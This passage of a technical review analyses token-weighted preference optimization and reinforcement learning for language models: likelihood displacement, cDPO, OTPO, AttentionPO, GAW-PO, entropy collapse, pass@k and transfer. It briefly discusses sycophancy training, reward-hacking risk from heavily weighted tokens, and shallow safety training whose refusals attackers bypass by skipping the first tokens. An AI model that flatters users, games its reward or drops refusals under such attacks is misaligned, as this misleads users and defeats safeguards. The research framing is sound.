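| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| ArenaHard (open requests, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (strict instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Pivotal pairs account for nearly all of the gain on MATH. But the two rounds used different questions and different sources of preference, and the comparison doesn't include a run on full-length pairs from the same verified questions. The gain could therefore come partly from the questions.

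### When both probabilities fall

DPO rewards only the margin, so the preferred response can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study this effect, known as likelihood displacement. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small DPO step of size $\eta$ along $g^+ - g^-$ changes them by

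$$\delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx \eta\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big), \qquad \delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx \eta\big(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2\big)$$

The margin grows by $\eta\lVert g^+ - g^-\rVert^2$, which is never negative, but the preferred response can still become less likely. For example, if $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, their inner product is 1.6. Per unit step, the log-probability of the preferred response then falls by 0.6 and that of the rejected response by 2.4. Similar responses are more prone to this because they tend to have similar gradients.

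Razin and colleagues found that the lost probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. Training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can therefore make it less safe, an effect they call unintentional unalignment. They scored each preference pair by how similar the model's internal states are on the two responses, and filtering out the pairs with high scores prevented the problem.

This matters for token-level methods because many of them deliberately use pairs that differ in few tokens. Even a single-token pair is not immune. Because the output layer scores a token by the inner product of the internal state and that token's vector, DPO pushes the internal state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In this invented example, both tokens in the pair begin a refusal:

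| Token | Output vector | Probability before | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot" (preferred) | (1, 0.2) | 0.5 | +0.08 | −0.016 |
| "Won't" (rejected) | (1, −0.2) | 0.3 | −0.08 | −0.176 |
| "Sure" | (0, 1) | 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.304 |

The two refusals have almost the same vector, so subtracting one from the other removes what they share, and what remains points towards "Sure". The example leaves out changes to the output vectors themselves, which do raise the preferred token.

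### cDPO: weights only in wrong solutions

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the token at which a wrong solution becomes hopeless. They sampled 64 continuations after each token and defined the critical token as the first one after which none succeeded and the success rate stayed below 5%. They found one in nearly all of 200 wrong solutions, which is close to guaranteed because a wrong solution always ends with no chance of success. More informatively, when they made the model write something else at that position, about 30% of continuations succeeded. In one example, replacing "owed", which always led to failure, with "paid" often led to the right answer. In 65% of solutions to school-level problems (GSM8K) and 87% of solutions to competition problems (MATH), critical tokens differed from the errors that human annotators had marked.

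For training, Lin and colleagues replace sampling with two auxiliary models, one fine-tuned on correct solutions and one on common wrong ones. With probabilities $P^p$ and $P^n$ from these models, a token's score is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{P^p(y_t)^2}{P^n(y_t)}$$

where $Z$ makes the scores of all possible next tokens sum to 1. Their method, cDPO, gives each token in the wrong solution the weight $1 - s_t$. If the correct-solution model gives "owed" 10% and the other gives it 60%, and "paid" has the rest, the weight of "owed" is 0.99. But the weight also rises with plain uncertainty. A harmless word with a probability of 10% under two models that agree gets a weight of 0.9, while one at 95% gets 0.05.

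cDPO leaves the weights in correct solutions at 1. Lin and colleagues argue that favouring some tokens there could inadvertently penalize other valid ones and shift the model's distribution in unwanted ways. The asymmetry has another effect. When both solutions open with the same words, standard DPO credits each word +1 and −1, which cancel. If cDPO gives a word in the wrong solution a weight of 0.2, a credit of +0.8 remains, and training reinforces the shared opening. This counteracts likelihood displacement. In their training curves, plain DPO lowered the probability of correct solutions as well as wrong ones, while cDPO raised the first and lowered the second.

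The scores below are averages over two Llama-3 models and DeepSeekMath-7B. RPO is DPO with an added term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| RPO | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

RPO doesn't select tokens, yet it achieves about 70% of cDPO's gain over DPO on both benchmarks. Most of that gain may therefore come from keeping correct solutions likely. cDPO's remaining 1.1-point lead over RPO on MATH500 is only five or six problems per model. cDPO also used twice the learning rate of the other methods to make up for its smaller weights.

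### Weights from matching, attention and gradients

Li and colleagues' method, OTPO, gives more weight to tokens that have a close match in the other response. It measures the distance $M_{ij}$ between the model's internal states at token $i$ of one response and token $j$ of the other. Optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, then produces a plan $\Gamma_{ij}$ that favours close pairs. A token's weight is the sum of its entries in the plan:

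$$w_i^+ = \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}, \qquad w_j^- = \sum_i \Gamma_{ij}$$

The weights in each response add up to the length of the shorter response. Li and colleagues reason that two responses to a question usually share the part that answers it and differ in the padding.

On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model, OTPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from DPO's 48.1% to 53.4%. Uniform weights with the same totals reached 52.6%, so balancing the totals accounts for 85% of the gain and matching tokens adds the other 0.8 points. Without the correction for length, OTPO's win rate was 47.6%, below DPO's 51.5%, because its answers were shorter. There is also reason to expect little benefit from emphasizing matched tokens, because content that both responses share cannot explain why one was better, and the opposite updates to matching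 tokens largely cancel.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, derive token weights from the model's own judgement. They show the model both responses, ask which is better, and record the last layer's attention from the one-token verdict to each token, averaged over both orders of the responses. This method, AttentionPO, keeps each response's total weight equal to its length, as in DPO, but the heaviest token in a response typically has about 30 times the average weight. The most heavily weighted tokens include "Yes", "No", "False" and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't".

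With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 60.8%, compared with 49.0% for DPO and 51.3% for OTPO. On ArenaHard it scored slightly below DPO (52.1% against 54.0%). With a less heavily trained version of the model, AttentionPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval (21.6% against 22.9%) but above it on ArenaHard (49.7% against 38.5%). Language models judged the responses in both benchmarks, so weights that reflect what a language model attends to as a judge may raise these scores more than they would raise ratings from human readers.

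GAW-PO targets likelihood displacement directly. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compute the gradient $g_t^-$ of each rejected token and its inner product with the gradient of the preferred response. They do the same with the average preferred gradient over the whole dataset, take the larger result as $s_t$, and set

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

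With GAW-PO's token weights $w_t$, the harmful term in the equation for the preferred response's log-probability becomes $\sum_t w_t \langle g^+, g_t^-\rangle$. GAW-PO gives the lowest weights to tokens with the largest inner products, such as correct arithmetic in an otherwise wrong answer. All weights are between 0.27 and 0.73, so GAW-PO also weakens the whole penalty on the rejected response. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so the weaker penalty cannot explain the entire gain.

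On Olmo-3-7B with the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.02. Two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for programming, account for almost three quarters of that difference, and GAW-PO lost 3.5 points on GPQA. Lowering $\beta$ made a bigger difference. DPO did best at 0.02 and lost almost all of its ability at 0.002, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82, at 0.002, which is higher than DPO's average at any setting. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

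| Method | Source of the weights | Tokens with the most weight | Responses weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Models of correct and wrong solutions | Those more typical of wrong solutions, and uncertain ones | Rejected |
| OTPO | Distances between internal states | Those with a close match in the other response | Both |
| AttentionPO | Attention while judging the pair | Those the verdict attends to | Both |
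| GAW-PO | Gradients | Those whose penalty interferes least with the preferred response | Rejected |

### Over-optimization and sycophancy

Over-optimization means that a model keeps improving on the training objective while its real quality stalls or declines. *ConfPO* (2025) applies SimPO's loss only to the tokens in which the model has low confidence, which are fewer than half of the total. It showed less over-optimization than SimPO and gained more quality for a given drift from the starting model. The paper's explanation is that leaving out unimportant tokens prevents pointless drift. Selecting the same share of tokens at random brought no improvement, so the gains depend on which tokens are chosen.

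Huang and colleagues warn that heavily weighted tokens are prone to reward hacking because they dominate the implicit reward. They argue that their loss guards against this because the weight also multiplies the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A token with a weight of 10 needs only a tenth of the usual change in log-probability to add the same amount to the margin, after which the pair contributes less to training. They derive this argument from the objective but don't measure reward hacking.

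Assigning credit to individual tokens can also make training less stable. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a preference is a noisy judgement of a whole response, and that dividing it among tokens can amplify the noise. They tested this with PPO and a learned reward model instead of DPO. At high learning rates, token-level credit was more prone to early instability than sentence-level credit, although it reached a higher reward in ordinary runs. Dividing the reward among sentences first, then among the tokens within each sentence, gave the highest reward and the most stable training.

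Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, measure it in Chinese-language therapy dialogues for autistic children, where a model should not praise a wrong answer or follow the child off topic. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite responses with as few edits as possible, which gave 912 training pairs of one sycophantic and one appropriate response. TD-DPO doubles the weight of the edited tokens in the rejected response and halves that of the shared ones. A human expert judged the models on 182 test cases, and the table gives the percentage of responses without sycophancy:

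| Model | Before preference training | DPO | OTPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 60.4 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 64.8 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 87.9 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

TD-DPO beats DPO by 17 cases on each of the first two models and by 9 on Qwen, where it beats OTPO by only 3. *ConfPO*'s method did worse than DPO on all three models, which Lai and colleagues attribute to only about 60% of the sycophantic tokens having low confidence. On Qwen, DPO and TD-DPO changed the edited tokens' probabilities by similar amounts, but DPO changed the shared tokens' probabilities more. DPO's responses were also more than twice as long and much more repetitive. TD-DPO's accuracy fell when the shared tokens' weight approached zero or the edited tokens' weight became too large.

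TD-DPO's advantage depends partly on the data. When the researchers dropped the requirement to make minimal edits, OTPO scored higher than TD-DPO on Qwen, 89.0% to 87.9%, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On a separate dataset that also tests whether a model accepts correct suggestions, TD-DPO reached 73.5% accuracy after training on part of it, compared with 70.8% for DPO.

In all of these experiments, the training pairs labelled sycophancy as the fault, so the results show that token weighting can remove a known fault more precisely. Raters can also mistakenly prefer the flattering response. The edited tokens would then be the flattery, and TD-DPO would penalize its absence. None of these studies trained on such pairs to test whether token weighting makes a model more sycophantic than plain DPO does.

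## Does concentrated training narrow what a model can do?

Concentrated training can narrow a model, depending on which tokens get the credit. In the one experiment that isolated token types, training on confident tokens in correct responses reduced the number of problems the model could solve when given 256 attempts at each. Training on uncertain tokens improved accuracy and preserved more variety. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR, which credits all tokens equally, also narrows models to some degree.

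### Two kinds of narrowing

Training can narrow a model by making its responses to the same prompt less varied, or by leaving it unable to solve some problems that it could once solve given many attempts. The first doesn't always lead to the second. For example, a model that used to solve quadratic equations by either factoring or the quadratic formula might now always use the formula, but it would still solve them.

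Average token entropy, which training software usually logs, measures neither kind directly. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of complete responses $Y$ to a prompt by whether the verifier accepts them:

$$H(Y) = h(p) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{correct}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong})$$

Here $p$ is the success rate and $h(p)$ is the entropy of the pass-or-fail outcome. Total entropy can fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes, which is an improvement, or because it settles on one wording for the same solution, which is mostly harmless. Losing solution strategies matters more, so Yu and colleagues group valid correct responses by strategy. If a share $q_z$ of these responses uses strategy $z$, the effective number of strategies is $\exp(-\sum_z q_z \log q_z)$. Two strategies used equally often count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as 1.38.

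Researchers usually measure lost problems using pass@k with a large $k$, which depends heavily on rare successes. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256. If training lowers the 1% to 0.1%, that chance drops to 23%, while pass@1 on the problem falls by less than a point. GRPO does little to prevent this. At a 1% success rate, a group of eight responses contains a success only 8% of the time, and otherwise the problem contributes nothing to training. Its success rate then depends on the side effects of training on other problems.

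### Why reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy

Suppose the model writes token $o$, to which it gave probability $\pi_o$, and the token gets credit $A$. He and colleagues show that the update changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_o = A\,(1-\pi_o), \qquad \Delta z_v = -A\,\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

The effect on entropy follows from a formula that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, adapt from earlier work. To first order, the entropy at a position changes by

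$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi_v,\; \Delta z_v\big)$$

Entropy falls when the logits of already likely tokens rise relative to the others. This invented position has two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%:

| Token written | Credit | Change in its logit | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (90%) | +1 | +0.1 | −0.04 |
| Unlikely (10%) | +1 | +0.9 | +0.36 |
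| Likely (90%) | −1 | −0.1 | +0.04 |
| Unlikely (10%) | −1 | −0.9 | −0.36 |

*CE-GPPO* (2025) sorts tokens into the same four cases. Because of the factor $1-\pi_o$, the likely token changes entropy only a ninth as much each time it occurs, but it occurs nine times as often. If both tokens earn the same credit on average, their effects cancel. Entropy falls if the likely token earns more. For the plain policy gradient with step size $\eta$ and exact token advantages $A_v$, the change is

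$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi_v,\; \pi_v A_v\big)$$

A trained language model tends to give higher probability to tokens that lead to success, so this covariance is usually positive. Cui and colleagues estimated it from whole responses while training Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed positive throughout and was highest on easy problems. Across 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

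Later measurements differ on how well covariance predicts entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the two. Yu and colleagues found that covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, and closely predicted its size. They used the actual logit changes, while the earlier paper calculated covariance from advantages, which assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in training. The formula based on logit changes is therefore well supported, but the one based on advantages is only a rough guide to real training runs.

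### Limiting the tokens that cost the most entropy

Cui and colleagues score each token by multiplying its log-probability's deviation from the batch average by its advantage's deviation from the batch average. In the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their method Clip-Cov removes about one in 5,000 of all tokens from the loss, chosen at random from those with high scores. KL-Cov instead penalizes changes to the model's predictions at the highest-scoring tokens. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as under GRPO and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 2.0 points for a 7B model and 6.4 points for a 32B model.

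Clip-Cov mainly protects unlikely tokens in wrong responses from being penalized, because it selects only tokens that score between 1 and 5. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with a probability of 1% in a wrong response with an advantage of −1 scores 4.3, while a token with a probability of 99% in a correct response with an advantage of +1 scores 0.29. High-probability tokens in correct responses usually score too low to be selected, and they lower entropy in many small steps.

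Clip-Cov doesn't always prevent collapse. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of six training methods, it gave Qwen2.5-3B the highest average accuracy, but the 7B run failed. Within 400 steps, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, responses grew to the length limit, and the share of responses with a boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a run in which Clip-Cov brought an early gain before response length collapsed. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful improvement, so the paper recommends reading entropy together with validation accuracy.

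### The dispute over pass@k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics and science benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

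With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to school-level problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing cannot explain the programming results either, because a program must pass all its tests.

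The researchers also tested whether reduced variety explains why the trained model could no longer solve some problems. They raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better, so reduced entropy is only part of the explanation. A higher temperature adds randomness at every token, which may not restore the particular choices that training suppressed.

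Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. This fits the finding that RLVR mostly moves probability among tokens that the base model already favoured. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) partly challenges this conclusion. Its method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The two results are compatible because the new reasoning came from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises pass@k at every $k$. They observed the loss they describe in specific training runs on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it has not been proven to be a limit of reinforcement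 learning.

### Learning only from failures

If reinforcing successes narrows a model, penalizing failures might improve it with less narrowing. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only the correct responses or only the wrong ones. On the 7B model, training on successes alone raised pass@1, but pass@k fell below the base model's beyond 8 attempts, and entropy dropped quickly. Training on failures alone kept entropy close to the base model's and improved pass@k for nearly every $k$. At 256 attempts, it generally did better than PPO and GRPO.

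The result for Qwen3-4B is less clear-cut. On the MATH test set, training on failures reached 94.0% with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, while GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Training on successes alone was the only method that did badly, with no improvement over the base model.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each update affects the tokens the model did not sample. Reinforcing one good token lowers the logits of all the others, including equally good ones. Penalizing a bad token raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so probability shifts mainly to tokens that were already likely.

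This can't be the whole explanation. In the plain policy gradient, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update, so crediting successes with +1 and failures with 0 is the same on average as crediting them with 0 and −1. The difference must come from sampling noise and from how repeated updates build on each other. When a model always solves a problem, using two methods equally often, training on successes reinforces whichever method happens to come up more in the sample. The even split can then drift towards one method, whereas training on failures leaves it unchanged because there are no failures to penalize. Such problems become more common as accuracy rises, which could explain much of the lost variety, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

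Training on failures can also make correct responses less likely. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves that an update lowers the probability of every response if all responses have similar gradients and the failures' gradients are much larger. Preference training has the same problem when the preferred and rejected responses are too similar.

### Confident and uncertain tokens, trained separately

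In the experiment that led to HAPO, He and colleagues trained separately on the confident (low-entropy) and uncertain (high-entropy) tokens of correct and wrong responses. They tracked pass@32 on AIME 2024 and tested the final models with up to 256 attempts on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH.

| Tokens trained on | During training | With up to 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, in correct responses | Average score and pass@32 kept improving | Generally above the base model |
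| Confident, in correct responses | Much slower to reach the same average score; entropy collapsed | Ahead of the base model at first, then below it |
| Uncertain, in wrong responses | Both measures improved, with more entropy left | Generally above the base model, and close to GRPO at many attempts |
| Confident, in wrong responses | Slower, with a lower average score | Well below the set of uncertain tokens in wrong responses |

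Among the token sets drawn from correct responses, training on confident tokens scored 12% lower on pass@32 than training on uncertain ones. One would expect this if low entropy limits how much a token can affect the outcome. In that case, reinforcing tokens that already have high probability would sharpen the model's predictions but teach it little about which choices succeed.

The small gradients of confident tokens could also explain the slow progress. But they cannot explain why the model performed worse than the base model, because a model that hardly changes keeps its old abilities. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reinforcing confident tokens narrows a model. It is weaker evidence that uncertain tokens are safe to train on in general. The runs lasted only 120 steps, with responses of at most 3,072 tokens, and the 12% gap amounts to at most four AIME problems.

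### Methods that favour uncertain tokens

Full training methods combine these effects, and their pass@32 scores follow a less clear pattern. The averages below come from He et al.'s results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Weighted-REINFORCE, from Zhu et al., trains on all responses but gives failures more weight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-8k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 71.1 |
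| GRPO | 52.1 | 68.8 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 59.8 | 68.8 |
| DAPO | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| KL-Cov | 60.4 | 72.6 |
| HAPO | 65.1 | 75.1 |

The last three methods mostly share DAPO's settings. HAPO did slightly better than DAPO on both models, while the top-20% mask did worse, by 4.0 points on the 7B model, even though its average accuracy there was slightly higher. This is only weak evidence that a hard mask narrows a model more than uniform credit does, because most of the gap comes from about three AIME 2024 problems. Weighted-REINFORCE did no better than GRPO on the smaller model and worse than the untrained model, so emphasizing failures doesn't reliably preserve coverage.

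Yu and colleagues measured variety more directly, by counting solution strategies. One of their six methods, EP-GRPO, adjusts each token's credit according to its entropy and adds a signal for intermediate progress. The table gives accuracy and pass@64 on MATH500, along with the effective number of strategies as a percentage of the base model's:

| Training | Accuracy, 3B | Pass@64, 3B | Strategies kept, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Pass@64, 7B | Strategies kept, 7B |
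|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Every trained model lost some variety. EP-GRPO lost the least, which suggests that favouring uncertain tokens need not narrow a model more than uniform credit does, but it was not the most accurate at either size. GTPO, whose entropy fell almost to zero early in training, was nearly as accurate as GRPO, but its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, was 3 to 7 points lower. Variety of strategies and pass@64 did not always fall together. On the 3B model, GRPO lost about 6% of its strategies while its pass@64 stayed level. Yu and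 colleagues trained each model only once, and most differences in pass@64 amount to fewer than ten of 500 problems.

*HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for selective training. On hard problems, the method drops the most confident tokens of correct responses from the loss and stops the update limits from excluding uncertain ones. Its lead over DAPO grew with the number of attempts. HTPO also treats easy problems and wrong responses differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that lead comes from the choice of tokens. To test that directly, one could train the same base model with uniform credit, a top-20% mask and a random 20% mask, then compare all three at 256 attempts.

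## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and hold under attack?

Three methods that concentrate credit on selected tokens beat their baselines on subjects outside their training, but most of the gains are small and based on few training runs. None of these studies tested whether the trained behaviour holds under deliberate attack. The closest evidence comes from safety training, which in several models changed mainly the first few tokens of a response, so attackers who bypassed those tokens avoided the refusal.

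### From mathematics to other subjects

A model that learned more mathematics than its baseline will often do better on other subjects too, because its whole training run went better. Beating the baseline on a new subject is therefore weak evidence that the method itself improves transfer.

Wang and colleagues tested their 32B models, trained almost entirely on mathematics, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Models trained on only the 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest entropy did clearly better than one trained on all tokens. This is the most demanding of the three transfer tests because programming, where code has to pass tests, is a different kind of task from mathematics. All the models used the settings recommended for DAPO, but each was trained only once. The accuracy curves were so noisy that Wang and colleagues smoothed them over ten measurements, and they give no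 final scores. Training on only high-entropy tokens had also made training more stable at this size, which could explain the lead on its own.

The other two tests used multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro covers 14 fields from law to physics, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Training | Model | Test | Baseline | Baseline score | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
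| HAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MMLU-Pro | GRPO | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| DelTA | Qwen3-8B-Base | GPQA-Diamond | DAPO | 43.4 | 50.0 |
| DelTA | Qwen3-8B-Base | MMLU-Pro, 600 questions | DAPO | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| DelTA | Qwen3-14B-Base | GPQA-Diamond | DAPO | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| DelTA | Qwen3-14B-Base | MMLU-Pro, 600 questions | DAPO | 70.8 | 72.3 |

HAPO, which gives uncertain tokens slightly more credit, beat GRPO in 11 of MMLU-Pro's 14 fields. But the comparison was uneven, because He and colleagues used previously released model weights for GRPO where available. On mathematics, DAPO alone achieved most of HAPO's lead over GRPO. The MMLU-Pro comparison leaves out DAPO, so how much the token weights contributed there is unknown. He and colleagues also don't say how many training runs the scores come from.

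The scores by field also suggest that much of the improvement over the untrained model has little to do with reasoning. Training on mathematics with GRPO raised the economics score from 7.4% to 48.2%, but the mathematics score only from 32.9% to 34.1%. Guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so the untrained model probably often failed to give a usable answer in economics. Some of HAPO's lead over GRPO could likewise come from answering in the right form more often.

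DelTA, which favours tokens typical of only correct or only wrong responses, had a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained it and DAPO once each with the same settings. DelTA's lead was smaller outside mathematics. For the 8B model, it was 3.5 points across the two tests, compared with 5.5 on the mathematics contests. For the 14B model, it was 1.6 points, compared with 4.8. The GPQA-Diamond gain was 13 of 198 questions for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. During the 8B training run, DAPO's reward levelled off and then slipped while its responses became shorter, so DelTA's lead may partly reflect a poor baseline run.

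### Newer and harder problems

Contests held after a model's release are a useful test within mathematics, because their problems cannot have been in its training data. Zhang and colleagues' seven contests fall on both sides of the release of the Qwen3 models in spring 2025. Averaging their published scores over the problems in each group gives:

| Model | Training | Four contests before the release | Three contests after the release |
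|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 27.0 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Top 20% by entropy | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DelTA | 33.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DAPO | 37.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Top 20% by entropy | 40.2 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DelTA | 43.9 | 34.7 |

DelTA led DAPO by about 6 points on the older contests and by 4.6 and 3.2 on the newer ones, so it keeps an advantage on unseen problems, though the advantage seems to shrink. The checkpoints were chosen using AIME 2025, one of the older contests. The entropy mask led DAPO by 1 to 2 points in most of these comparisons. Its lead at 14B was 1.7 points over all seven contests, compared with the 3.0 Wang and colleagues found on their own benchmarks.

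Pass@k also reflects difficulty, because a problem that a model solves once in 32 attempts is near the limit of its ability. According to *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, MCPO's lead over GRPO grew with the number of attempts and reached 13.8 points at 32, about twice its lead with one. Here concentrated credit coincided with broader coverage of competition problems, although MCPO's much longer answers may also explain this.

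### TR-GRPO: more weight on confident tokens

Le, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, also aim for better generalization but favour the opposite tokens, with a method called TR-GRPO that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigned high probability. They argue that operators, brackets and variable names are usually predictable but can ruin a solution if wrong, while many unlikely tokens are ordinary words that are easy to replace.

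The theoretical case starts from a bound on the loss with new data:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta') + \dots \;\approx\; L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\rVert + \dots$$

The dots stand for smaller terms. The bound is low if the training loss is low and stays low when the parameters $\theta$ move by up to a small distance $\rho$. The gradient's length measures how sharply the loss changes nearby. Unlikely tokens contribute most to this sharpness because their gradients are large, so TR-GRPO gives them less weight.

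This argument doesn't cover transfer between subjects, because "new data" here means more samples from the training distribution. It is incomplete even for those samples, because the bound concerns the gradient of the original loss at the final parameters. Smaller weights shorten the updates during training, but that doesn't guarantee that this gradient is small.

The weights come from the formula

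$$w = \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,[\sigma(p/\tau) - \mu],\; 1,\; 1.4\big)$$

with $\alpha = 2$, $\mu = 0.25$ and $\tau = 9$. As printed, it gives every token the same weight. Since $p/\tau$ is at most 0.11, the expression before clipping lies between 0.50 and 0.56, and the lower limit raises all of these values to 1. The code may multiply $p$ by $\tau$ instead of dividing. In that case, tokens with a probability above 33% would get a weight of 1.4, and those below 12% a weight of 1. The published results fit this reading: at $\tau = 0.5$ it makes all weights equal, and the accuracy Le and colleagues report for that setting is the same as GRPO's.

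Separate models were trained for logic puzzles, mathematics, and questions that require searching Wikipedia. In the table below, the mathematics rows show averages over five benchmarks for two training sets.

| Task | Model | GRPO | TR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 39 | 63 |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 77 | 91 |
| Logic puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85 | 88 |
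| Mathematics, first training set | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics, second training set | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| Search questions | Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8 | 27.3 |
| Search questions | Qwen3-4B | 35.2 | 40.2 |

These results show that the method can work on several kinds of task, but they don't show that learning one task helps with another. The logic puzzles involve three to seven people in both training and testing, so they don't test transfer to harder puzzles. Some of the search questions come from datasets outside the training data, but they require the same skill as the training questions.

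The largest gain, on the puzzles with the 3B model, is also hard to trust. Le and colleagues chose $\tau$ using the same benchmark. Lowering it from 9 to 7 cut accuracy from 63% to 46%, although on the likely reading of the formula this changes no token's weight by more than about 0.1. Such a large drop from such a small change suggests that accuracy varies a lot between runs. It counts in the method's favour that random weights reached only 41% and inverted weights 39%.

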